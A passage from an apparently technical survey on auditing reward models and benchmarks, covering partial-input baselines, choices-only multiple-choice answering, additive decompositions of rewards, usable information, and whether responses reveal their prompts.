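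GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56 and 59 percent with no special training, so they were evidently not using this rule. Two small Qwen models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7 percent. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. The smaller Qwen judge lost 98 or 99 points, depending on the training run, and the larger one lost 31 or 36. The larger model had lost fewer than 5 points before training.

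All of these judges were given the same data and cue, but only those trained on the labels came to depend on the cue. They would also have topped the leaderboard, 41 points ahead of GPT-4.1. Their loss of accuracy revealed the problem. An auditor who checked only whether the answers moved with the cue would have missed it, because the wrong answers seldom landed on the new last step with reasoning.

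Balepur and Rudinger (2024) ask the same question about multiple-choice tests in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* Language models can often pick the right answer without seeing the question, so some may owe their high rankings to this skill. They assembled 820 questions in pairs that have the same two choices but different answers. For example, "the sun" answers one question and "the rain" answers the other. A model that ignores the question can't do better than chance on these pairs.

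Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on the new set as on the original questions. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order) was 0.88 with five worked examples and 0.91 with ten. No model's rank depended mainly on answering from the choices. But the order would also stay the same if all the models relied on cues in the choices to a similar degree, so the result is better evidence about the ranking than about each model's accuracy.

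### Answering without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the answer choices without the questions from three benchmarks, ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly academic subjects) and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5 percent. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the models may have identified the right answers by their writing style. Preference pairs could have the same weakness if the chosen and rejected responses come from different systems.

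The researchers tested three explanations, one of which was that the models had memorized the test. To check this, they showed the models each question but made the choices useless by leaving them blank, omitting them, or repeating the right answer four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline just once, and barely, so there was little sign of memorization. This check would miss a model that had seen the choices in a different order.

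Another explanation was that the models compared the choices with each other. If three numbers are odd and one is even, a model might pick the even one. To test this, the researchers showed each choice separately and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted k choices including the right one, it scored 1/k, the chance of picking the right one at random from those k. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong choices, and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse with separate choices than with all four together, which suggests that comparison helped. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with separate choices, so they probably relied on features of the individual endings.

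The third explanation was that the models worked out the question from the choices. To test this, the researchers asked them to write a question that fit the choices and then answer it. This gave about the same accuracy as the choices alone on ARC and MMLU, and in 11 of 12 combinations it worked better than giving the model a random question from the test. The researchers also read a sample of Llama 2's questions for ARC. Among 43 cases where the model chose the right answer and its question was answerable, 42 percent of its questions had the same meaning as the original, compared with none when it chose a wrong answer.

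Guessing the question from the choices explains only part of the models' success. It requires identifying what the choices have in common and then using knowledge to pick the right one, which is quite different from relying on the fact that contradictions often contain "not".

Newer models appear to answer correctly from the choices alone more often. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models, including some that write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on ARC from the choices alone, where guessing would get about 25 percent. Reasoning improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning helped only slightly.

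In their written reasoning on 180 samples from ARC, models recalled facts about the choices, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns and guessed the question. Some used shallow cues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the original question 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it answered incorrectly.

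Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. In one of several checks the researchers ran, GPT-5 read the reasoning and correctly identified the model's choice more than 90 percent of the time. This shows that the reasoning fits the answer, but a model could still settle on an answer first and then invent a question to suit it. The researchers treat the reasoning as "soft evidence".

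Changing the choices gives firmer evidence. One ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat. Given only these choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle, so it had been using a shortcut.

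*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into an automatic test. Three models see only the answer choices, pick an answer and guess what the question was. The test flags a question as having a shortcut only if they pick the right answer but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, models could answer 83 percent of the questions from the choices alone, but the test flagged only 6 percent. Removing the flagged questions from all 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

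The 6 percent figure depends on an AI judge to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human labels 82 percent of the time. The figure also depends on accepting that guessing the question is a legitimate method. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) instead treats success without the question as a shortcut inherent in multiple-choice tests. It recommends that models write their own answers and that another model compare these with a reference answer. The rankings of several models changed significantly under this method.

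Which view is right depends on what the test is for. A model that works out the question from the choices still needs the relevant knowledge to answer it, so the item can measure that knowledge. But the item can't show that the model would use the question if given it. An audit of a reward model needs to check whether the model uses the prompt, because a model that can infer the usual prompt from a response may still score the response wrongly when the actual prompt is unusual.

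Xu and Gao similarly could not determine why their classifier succeeded on the agent logs. This simple classifier scored each step by its words, without seeing any other step, and found the error in all 311 logs. The error might be plain from the step itself, or inserting it might have left a trace in the wording. Deleting phrases that recurred across the faulty steps reduced accuracy only to 98.4 percent, and the classifier relied most on common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

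### What each result supports

The table assumes that the baseline is about as capable as the full-input model and has enough training data.

| Partial-input score | What it supports about the dataset | What it supports about a full-input model |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above chance | The visible part helps predict the label. The reason could be an artifact, general knowledge or a good guess at the missing part. | The model could do this well without the missing part. Finding out whether it ignores that part requires changing it and checking the model's answers. |
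| Near chance | The baseline found no useful pattern in the visible part. A stronger baseline might find one, and patterns that need both parts remain possible. | If the model scores well above chance, it is probably using the missing part, though perhaps only through a trivial pattern. |

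## How can a reward be split into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not?

A reward is a single number, so an auditor can't tell from it how much comes from the response alone. The auditor can estimate this by scoring the same responses under many prompts and separating what stays the same from what changes. The estimate depends on which prompts the auditor chooses. Standard training also leaves one component of the reward undetermined, which the auditor must deal with first.

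### What training on pairs leaves open

The Bradley–Terry model turns the rewards of two responses, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(x, A)) gives σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

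Now add any function of the prompt, c(x), to every reward. The gap becomes

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the ranking of that prompt's responses, the preference probability or the loss, because the term cancels when two responses are compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves this. Training on pairs therefore cannot determine the prompt-only term.

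In practice this term can still be informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to remove it by subtracting each prompt's average reward, measured on separately generated responses, from every score for that prompt. They then used the scores to select the top 30 percent of a pool of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings from 0 to 4. For all six reward models in their main analysis, the responses selected after the subtraction were rated 0.07 to 0.33 points lower than those selected without it. Three of these models had learned only from pairwise preferences, yet their scores still contained useful information about differences between prompts, which the loss did not require.

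### Three parts of a reward

Any reward can be written as a sum of three terms:

r(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y)

Here f is the prompt-only term, g is the response-only part, and h is the prompt-dependent part, which depends on the combination of prompt and response. Suppose a reward model scores two responses under two prompts as follows.

| | Response A | Response B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
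| First prompt | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Second prompt | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The average reward is 3.5 under each prompt, so f is 3.5 for both. Response A averages 1 point above that and B averages 1 point below, so g is +1 for A and −1 for B. The remainder, h, is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B under the first prompt, and the signs switch under the second. Adding the parts for A under the first prompt gives its reward, 3.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.

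When we compare A with B, f cancels and the response-only gap is 2. The prompt-dependent part adds 1 to this gap under the first prompt and subtracts 1 under the second, so the total gap falls from 3 to 1. The Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A falls from 95 to 73 percent.

The model still scores A higher than B under both prompts. If B is the right answer to the second prompt, the model ranks that pair incorrectly, even though its scores moved in the right direction. The ranking would reverse only if the prompt-dependent gap favored B by more than the response-only gap favors A.

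These values of g and h depend on a convention, because we could add 1 to g for response A and subtract 1 from h for A under both prompts without changing any reward. To prevent this, we require h to average zero across the prompts for each response and across the responses for each prompt. The response-only part is then an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts the auditor includes and how much weight each one gets.

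If the first prompt counts three times as much as the second, the response-only gap is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. If the auditor instead weights the prompts equally and adds a third, under which B beats A by 10 points, that gap becomes (3 + 1 − 10)/3 = −2, so the response-only part now favors B although the model hasn't changed. Similarly, if most of an auditor's prompts ask for a syntactic inversion, a good reward model will appear to favor "Covered with snow were the trees" regardless of the prompt.

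### The additive projection

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, used the same kind of averaging to test classifiers that receive an image and a text. Their method takes N examples and runs the classifier on all N² combinations of a text and an image, including the mismatched ones. For each original example, it then replaces the classifier's output with

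(average for this text over all images) + (average for this image over all texts) − (average over everything)

Hessel and Lee call this an additive projection. They prove that, of all functions that add a text score to an image score, it has the smallest squared error against the classifier's outputs over the N² combinations. In the two-by-two example, with prompts and responses in place of texts and images, the projection gives A 4.5 and B 2.5 under both prompts.

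The gap in accuracy between the classifier and its projection shows how much the classifier gains from combining the inputs. LXMERT, a model pretrained on images and text, scored 70.3 percent on VQA v2, the dataset with paired images, while its projection scored 40.5 percent, so LXMERT was combining the image and the question. Always giving the most common answer scored only 23.4 percent, so LXMERT could also get some answers right by adding up separate evidence from each.

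The results differed on seven tasks whose data had not been balanced in this way, such as classifying the intent behind Instagram posts. Models that could combine the inputs usually beat a linear model that could only add separate scores. Yet on six of the seven tasks, the projection of the best such model did about as well as the model itself. Beating a simpler model was therefore poor evidence that a model combined the image with the text.

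The projection removes some patterns entirely. In the exclusive-or example, where the label is 1 if the prompt bit and the response bit differ, every row and column averages 0.5, so the projection is 0.5 for all four combinations.

Hessel and Lee suggest using the method on premises and hypotheses in natural language inference, and the calculation would be the same for prompts and responses. The projection removes more from a reward model than from an image-and-text classifier, because an additive classifier can still use both inputs, while an additive reward f(x) + g(y) ranks the responses to a prompt by g(y) alone. The projection's pair accuracy is therefore the accuracy of g(y), which, unlike a separately trained response-only baseline, is part of the reward model under audit.

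The auditor must score every response with every prompt, so 500 prompts with two responses each require 500,000 scores. Hessel and Lee recommend using only the evaluation set, or repeated random samples of about 500 examples if that set is too large. Most of the combinations also make little sense. A reward model might have to score both snow sentences as answers to a question about the surface area of a cube, and the auditor may learn little from its preference there about how it handles plausible prompts.

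### Solving for the response-only gap

Mao and colleagues designed a split specifically for reward models. They work with the gap between two responses, which removes the prompt-only term, and write it as

Δr(x, A, B) = Δr₁(x, A, B) + Δr₂(A, B)

Here Δr₁ is the prompt-dependent gap and Δr₂ is the response-only gap. To decide how much of the total gap belongs to each, the method uses every gap to generate a random preference label. The table gives the probability that each label favors A.

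| Label | Probability of favoring A |
|---|---|
| Full | σ(Δr) for the actual prompt |
| Prompt-averaged | The average of σ(Δr) over prompts |
| Prompt-dependent | σ(Δr₁) for the actual prompt |
| Response-only | σ(Δr₂) |

They then set two conditions using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

1. The mutual information between the prompt-dependent label and the prompt-averaged label must be zero.
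2. The response-only label must have the same mutual information with the prompt-averaged label as with the full label. It therefore can't contain extra information that comes from the actual prompt.

A useless solution also meets these conditions. If Δr₁ is +∞ and Δr₂ is −∞, one label always favors A and the other always favors B. Both labels are then constant, so every mutual information is zero. To rule this out, Mao and colleagues also maximize the entropy, or overall uncertainty, of the prompt-dependent label, which is highest when the label favors A and B equally often.

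They prove that the second condition holds whenever Δr₂ depends only on the responses. They also prove that the following equation, applied to every pair, gives an optimal solution:

average over prompts of σ(Δr(x, A, B) − Δr₂(A, B)) = 1/2

The expression inside σ is Δr₁, so the equation requires the prompt-dependent part to favor neither response on average. The equation also makes Δr₂ positive exactly when the model's average probability of preferring A is above 50 percent.

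The equation is stricter than the conditions that led to it. Those conditions apply to labels across the whole dataset, and with several pairs, other splits could also satisfy them. Requiring an even balance for every pair is a sensible further choice, but it doesn't follow from the information theory.

Mao and colleagues solve the equation by binary search. The average falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so there is only one solution for each pair. If all rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum, Δr₂ must lie between (minimum − maximum) and (maximum − minimum). The algorithm tries the midpoint of this range. If the average is above 1/2, the guess is too low and the search continues in the upper half. Otherwise, it continues in the lower half. The search stops when the range is small enough.

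Suppose the gaps under three equally weighted prompts are 3, 2 and 1, and rewards lie between 0 and 10.

| Guess for Δr₂ | Average of σ(Δr − Δr₂) | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | 0.394 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.656 | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| 1.875 | 0.527 | 1.875 to 2.5 |

The search converges on Δr₂ = 2. The prompt-dependent gaps are then 1, 0 and −1, which give probabilities of 0.731, 0.5 and 0.269. The average of these probabilities is exactly 0.5.

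### Why not take a plain average?

The plain average of 3, 2 and 1 is also 2, because these gaps are symmetric. In other cases the two methods can favor different responses. Mao and colleagues give an example in which response A has a reward of 1,000,000 under 0.1 percent of prompts and 0 under the rest, while response B has a reward of 0 under those prompts and 1 under the rest. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, so a plain average strongly favors A even though the model scores B higher under 99.9 percent of prompts. Solving their equation gives a response-only gap of about −0.998, which favors B.

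They attribute the problem to prompt shifts. Training allows any constant to be added to all the rewards for one prompt, so rewards under different prompts may not be comparable, and averaging them mixes different scales. This is a good objection when each response has its own set of prompts, because the constants then don't cancel. But in their example both responses have the same set, so the constants cancel and the problem comes only from the reward gaps between the responses. The logistic function fixes this by limiting how much any prompt can contribute. A gap of 20 already gives a preference probability close to 1, so a gap of a million contributes almost no more.

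Mao and colleagues' method is less simple than plain averaging over a fixed set of prompts. Plain averages give each response its own score, so the gap between responses A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Their method gives a gap for each pair, and those gaps need not add up this way.

### Which prompts count?

Hessel and Lee give every prompt the same weight. Mao and colleagues instead give more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced the two responses. By Bayes' rule,

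P(x | A, B) = P(x) × P(A, B | x) / P(A, B)

They sample prompts from the dataset, which accounts for P(x), and weight each by P(A, B | x), the probability of getting both responses from that prompt. If a language model wrote the responses independently, this probability is P(A | x) × P(B | x), which an auditor with access to the model's parameters can calculate from its token probabilities.

For other datasets, they use a rough substitute that gives the pair's own prompt a fixed weight p and divides 1 − p equally among the remaining K − 1 sampled prompts. The choice of p can largely determine the result. For example, a reward model might have a gap of 3 under the pair's own prompt and 0 under all others, so its preference depends entirely on having that prompt. Solving the equation for this model gives the following response-only gaps.

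| Weight on the pair's own prompt | Response-only gap | Prompt-dependent gap under that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |

When p is 1, the method counts the whole reward as response-only. Mao and colleagues describe this as a pessimistic estimate, since no other prompt is available to show that the preference would change. The exact weights may often come close to this extreme, with nearly all the weight on a single prompt, because a long, specific response is far more probable after its own prompt than after an unrelated one. Anyone who reports a response-only share should therefore report the weights too.

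### Does the split find a known bias?

Mao and colleagues tested the method on data to which they had added a length bias. They selected pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which compares Reddit comments by their upvotes, so that the preferred response was longer in 80 percent of cases. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B and calculated both gaps at four points during training.

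With ordinary training, the response-only gap rose quickly for pairs whose preferred response was longer and fell for the others. The prompt-dependent gap rose more gradually. The method therefore correctly assigned the length bias to the response-only part.

Another test added a second version of some pairs with the labels reversed. Each new prompt ended with an instruction to be as long or as short as possible, whichever made the originally rejected response the right one. A reward model could learn both versions by using the prompt, but with ordinary training the response-only part came to dominate and strongly favored the originally rejected responses. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, fell from 52.0 percent with the original data to 46.4 percent. A variant of training that favored pairs with small response-only gaps reached 51.6 percent. All three accuracies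 are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the change in the gaps is more informative.

Reddit users wrote the responses in SHP, so exact generation probabilities were unavailable and these tests presumably used the rough weights. The tests show that the method can detect the direction of a strong bias, but not that it measures the bias accurately.

Mao and colleagues name the additive form as their main limitation. An additive split always exists, because whatever Δr₂ leaves out goes into Δr₁, but the parts may not match how the reward arises. They explored this with an artificial reward that multiplied a response's length by a score for how well it suited the prompt. The method couldn't recover the two factors, but it gave smaller response-only gaps to most pairs in which the preferred response was shorter, so it still reflected the length bias. They advise against using the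 prompt-dependent part alone as a reward, because the values may be wrong.

The method also needs a separate, stable score for each response. Mao and colleagues exclude models that read two responses together and pick the better one, because the order of the responses can affect the result. This rules out many AI judges. They also exclude the implicit rewards from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, because these rewards can be very unstable when the prompt and response don't match.

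### How much information does the prompt add?

The splits above describe an existing reward model, whereas usable information measures how much an input helps a given class of models predict a label. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the concept with the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In standard information theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

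Let V be a class of models, such as all the versions of one neural network that training could produce. Xu and colleagues define the remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given an input X, as the lowest average loss that any model in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = minimum over models in V of the average of −log₂ p(Y | X)

The usable information in X is how much X reduces this loss compared with having no input, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X). The class V must include models that ignore the input, so usable information can't be negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

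Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) turned this into a practical procedure in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They fine-tuned one copy of a model with the input and another with an empty string in its place, then subtracted the first copy's average loss on new examples from the second's.

For preference pairs, the prompt should carry no information by itself. If the order of the responses is random, the prompt can't reveal whether the better one comes first. What matters is how much the prompt adds once the model has the responses. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended usable information to this kind of question while studying what the internal layers of language models encode. Applied to preference data, their formula is

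information added by the prompt = H_V(label | responses) − H_V(label | responses and prompt)

The first term is the loss of a response-only baseline, and the second is the loss of a full-input model from the same class. If the baseline gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 on every pair, its loss is 0.51 bits. If the full-input model gives it 0.9, its loss is 0.15 bits and the prompt adds 0.36 bits. The prompt can add at most 1 bit. It does so in the exclusive-or example if the models can compare the two bits, but it adds nothing there if they can only add a prompt score to a response score.

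This measure can detect use of the prompt that doesn't change accuracy. Suppose human preferences follow the two-by-two example, so people choose A 95 percent of the time under the first prompt and 73 percent under the second. The best guess is A under both prompts, so accuracy is 84 percent with or without the prompt. Knowing the prompt still improves the predicted probabilities, which adds about 0.07 bits.

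In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) measured how much usable information response length provides in preference datasets. For T5-base, a small language model, the full input in the SHP dataset contained 0.117 bits of usable information about which response people preferred. The difference in length alone contained 0.066 bits, more than half as much. For a model that is equally confident about every pair, these figures correspond to accuracies of about 70 and 65 percent. The full input added 0.069 bits beyond length, so length was an important cue but not the only one. Repeating the test with the complete responses in place of length would show what the prompt adds.

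Ethayarajh and colleagues also calculate the measure for single examples, as the difference between the two models' log probabilities for the correct label. On preference data, the equivalent would subtract the response-only model's log probability from the full-input model's. A large positive value would mean that the prompt helps predict the label, as with the snow sentences. A negative value would mean that the prompt made the labeled answer less likely. The label could then be wrong, since Ethayarajh and colleagues found mislabeled examples among those with the lowest values in two datasets.

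The estimates are sensitive to overfitting. After Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten passes through the data, usable information on the test set was at its lowest, while accuracy had declined only slightly. The models began to assign less probability to the correct labels before they started to get them wrong. An auditor who trains the full-input model for too long could therefore conclude that the prompt adds little when it adds a lot.

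## Is it always a fault when a reward ignores the prompt?

A scorer that relies mostly on the response will sometimes prefer the wrong answer, because the same answer can be right for one request and wrong for another. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,097 items built around this problem. For each item, language models wrote four responses to one task in different styles, then four prompts that each make a different response the best one. One task is to define "armed robbery". A terse, formal response fits a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one fits a prompt about explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

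A scorer that ignores the prompt ranks the four responses the same way every time. In any pair, each response is the better answer to one prompt, so this scorer gets exactly half of the comparisons right. Its top-ranked response is the best answer to only one prompt in four. The highest scores among the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested were 70.0 percent on pairs and 49.3 percent on choosing the best of four. A Tulu 3 model trained with direct preference optimization scored 55.4 and 31.1 percent, not much better than the 50 and 25 percent a scorer gets by ignoring the prompt.

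Zhou and Li kept differences in general quality small, for instance by checking that the answers to math and coding tasks were correct. In ordinary preference data those differences are often large, and a scorer should use them.

### Quality that holds under almost any prompt

A response with an arithmetic mistake, a false statement or an incoherent sentence is nearly always worse than the same response without it, whatever the prompt. A scorer is therefore right to penalize these errors even when the prompt is hidden. This applies to the wrong answers in RewardBench 2 that call the triangle obtuse.

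The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it should apply in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) applies this distinction to preference data and argues that many, perhaps most, of the judgments in it are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

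Even a preference for good writing isn't right for every prompt. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, saying that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. UltraRM, a reward model, still agreed with the original human preferences on 71.9 percent of pairs, down from 77.1 percent without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72.0 to 39.3 percent. Scoring good writing higher despite such an instruction would suit most users, but not a teacher who wants a flawed essay for students to correct.

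In some datasets, a judge can pick the preferred response in most pairs from general quality alone. Preference Bench supplies a scoring criterion with each pair, but when Pitis and colleagues withheld it from nine models, no model's accuracy changed by more than about two points. The models still had the prompt, so this shows only that they rarely needed the criterion.

The response-only part of a reward is not an error in itself. If people's preferences, averaged over prompts, favor response A over B by 2 points, an accurate reward model will also have a response-only gap of 2 points. The gap is a fault if it is larger than people's preferences justify, or if it comes from a feature such as length. An auditor who finds that 60 percent of a reward is response-only needs an estimate of the same share in human judgments before calling it too much.

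### When the response reveals the prompt

A worked solution to a math problem usually restates the problem's numbers, so deleting the question may remove little information. Models can also sometimes work out a missing multiple-choice question from its answer choices, as Balepur and colleagues found.

Research on recovering hidden prompts gives some idea of how much responses reveal about their prompts. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a model to reconstruct a prompt from many ordinary responses to it. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) reduced the number of responses to five, but notes that the method has trouble when the responses are very short or uninformative.

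A reward model normally sees only one response at a time, so the work of Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) in *PTP* is more relevant. They generated text with a chat model, reversed the order of its tokens, and trained a second model to predict each previous token. After further training on 400 prompts and their responses, this model could read a response backwards and continue into the prompt. On 100 new prompts, its exact-match score was 64.8 percent when a small Qwen model had written the responses and 17 percent when Llama 2 7B had written them.

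Suhail and colleagues define an exact match as an identical prompt, but their figure of 64.8 percent may instead be a share of matching tokens. If 64.8 percent of the prompts matched in full, the average token-overlap score for Qwen would be at least that high, but it is 63.6 percent. On a measure of similar meaning, the reconstructions scored 86 percent for Qwen and 84 percent for Llama. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a rival method that recovered almost none of the right words scored 65 percent.

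Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) say in *GPT, But Backwards* that no existing method can reliably recover a model's input from its output text alone. The general request is easier to recover than its wording, and may be enough for judging a response. But these methods train a model specifically to find the prompt, so their success shows only that the text contains the information. A reward model trained on preferences may never learn to extract it.

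In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) used prompt recovery to score responses. A language model reads the response and guesses the instruction behind it, and the reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. They tested the method with 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25 percent. It averaged 59.6 percent on the part of the benchmark built around off-topic responses, but only 27.2 percent on math and 27.9 percent on factual accuracy.

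Responses often reveal their topic, but this rarely helps to identify a wrong answer on the right topic. It can help if, for example, the question is which animal symbolizes the United States and the response says pandas, because the model may guess that the question was about China. The method's advantage over ordinary AI judges was largest on long responses, which contain more clues. A short answer such as "96" could fit many questions.

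In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the prompt's meaning, rather than its wording, from the response. They represented each prompt by the internal state of Llama 3 8B at the prompt's last token. For each response, they used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's internal state with a small number of active features, here 192. They then trained a decoder to predict the prompt's representation from the response's features. They measured fit by the squared error of this prediction, so a low error means the response matches the prompt well.

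The decoder's training data had four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The four differ in style and length but answer the same request, so the decoder should learn to rely on features that reflect the request. Lu and colleagues tested it on 300 preferred responses from helpfulness, math and safety data, each paired with a longer or more flattering rewrite. The original had the lower error in 87.7 percent of pairs. The figure was 83.3 percent for a decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each, so training on several responses per prompt helped.

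When the decoder had to choose between the preferred and the rejected response, it was right 48.7 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that their measure adds information that preference labels don't contain. It also means that two responses can fit a prompt equally well even when one is much better. They acknowledge that a false answer can score well if it stays on topic, and that a proper refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic.

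Their theory also has no category for general quality. It divides the causes of a response into the user's intention and "artifacts" that are independent of that intention. Valid arithmetic would be good under almost any prompt, so it counts as an artifact, along with padding and flattery.

### When does hiding the prompt do no harm?

Pitis and colleagues derive a bound on a reward model's error when it has to guess the context of a request. The same algebra works if the missing context is the whole prompt. Let c be the real prompt and ĉ the scorer's guess. Write Δ for the true reward gap between two responses and Δ̂ for the scorer's estimate of it. Then

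|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The left side is the scorer's total error. The right side is the error it would make even with the real prompt, plus the change caused by its wrong guess about the prompt. If the true gap is 2 and the scorer would estimate 1.5 with the real prompt but 1 with its guess, the total error is 1, with 0.5 from each source.

Hiding the prompt adds no error if the guessed prompt ĉ matches the true prompt c. It also adds none if the scorer's gap between the two responses is the same under both prompts, as it should be when one response is better under almost any prompt.

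The guess is most likely to fail when the two responses suggest different prompts. In the LLMBar pair about the cube, "96" suggests a request for a number, and the formula suggests a request for a method. Each response suits the prompt it suggests, so you need the real prompt to tell which is better. The same problem arises when a user asks for something unusual, because the scorer will tend to guess a more common request.

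### Separating legitimate signal from a shortcut

Suppose a response-only baseline orders 80 percent of a benchmark's pairs correctly. Three controls could help explain why, and the table gives the result each explanation predicts.

| Control | One response is better under almost any prompt | The responses reveal the prompt | The label follows an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the pairs with the prompt hidden | They do well and can point to the flaw | They do well and can guess the prompt | They do little better than chance |
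| The auditor looks for a prompt that reverses the correct order | Few sensible prompts do this | Such prompts exist, and the baseline's choice becomes wrong | Such prompts exist, and the baseline's choice becomes wrong |
| The auditor removes restatements of the prompt from the responses | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same, unless the restatement was the artifact |

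People may share a model's bias toward longer responses and would then also do well on pairs with a length artifact. They may miss a mathematical error that a strong model can find. They would therefore need to know the subject and give reasons for their choices.

The human control has a precedent in visual question answering, where people who couldn't see the image did worse than a network that had learned which answers were common. Pitis and colleagues came close to running this control on preference pairs. In samples of 100, people agreed with 97 percent of the labels in one version of the dataset and 95 percent in another, but they saw the context each time, and the paper gives no figure for people without it.

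Zhou and Li's benchmark already contains pairs whose correct order reverses. Pitis and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which two contexts for the same prompt favor opposite responses. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response about vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza is better for a nutrition class, while one about sales and supply chains is better for a business competition.

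Without the context, the nine models scored between 49 and 52 percent, as the design ensures. When the context was a short criterion, they scored between 68 and 99 percent, and the highest score came from a model that Pitis and colleagues had trained on similar examples. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90 percent with a criterion but only 75 percent with a description of the user's situation, which leaves more for the judge to infer.

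These datasets test whether a scorer uses the context when it has to. They can't show how much of the response-only accuracy on an ordinary benchmark is legitimate, because they are designed so that general quality doesn't help identify the better response. To measure that, an auditor would have to take ordinary pairs that the baseline gets right and try to write sensible prompts that reverse the preference, much as Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises.

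The remaining control is to remove the restatements and score the responses again. In one of several attacks on their method, Wang and colleagues added a paraphrase of the instruction to a rejected response, and the method remained more accurate than ordinary AI judges under the attacks. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, analyze how verbatim repetition of the prompt helps recover it, but don't study rewards. Neither experiment includes the control, which would be hard to run cleanly in math, where the restated numbers are part of the working.

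### When using the prompt is the mistake

A reward can also depend on aspects of the prompt that shouldn't matter, such as the exact wording of a request. Zhou and Li write two paraphrases of every prompt and check whether a reward model ranks the prompt's four responses in the same order under the original and both paraphrases.

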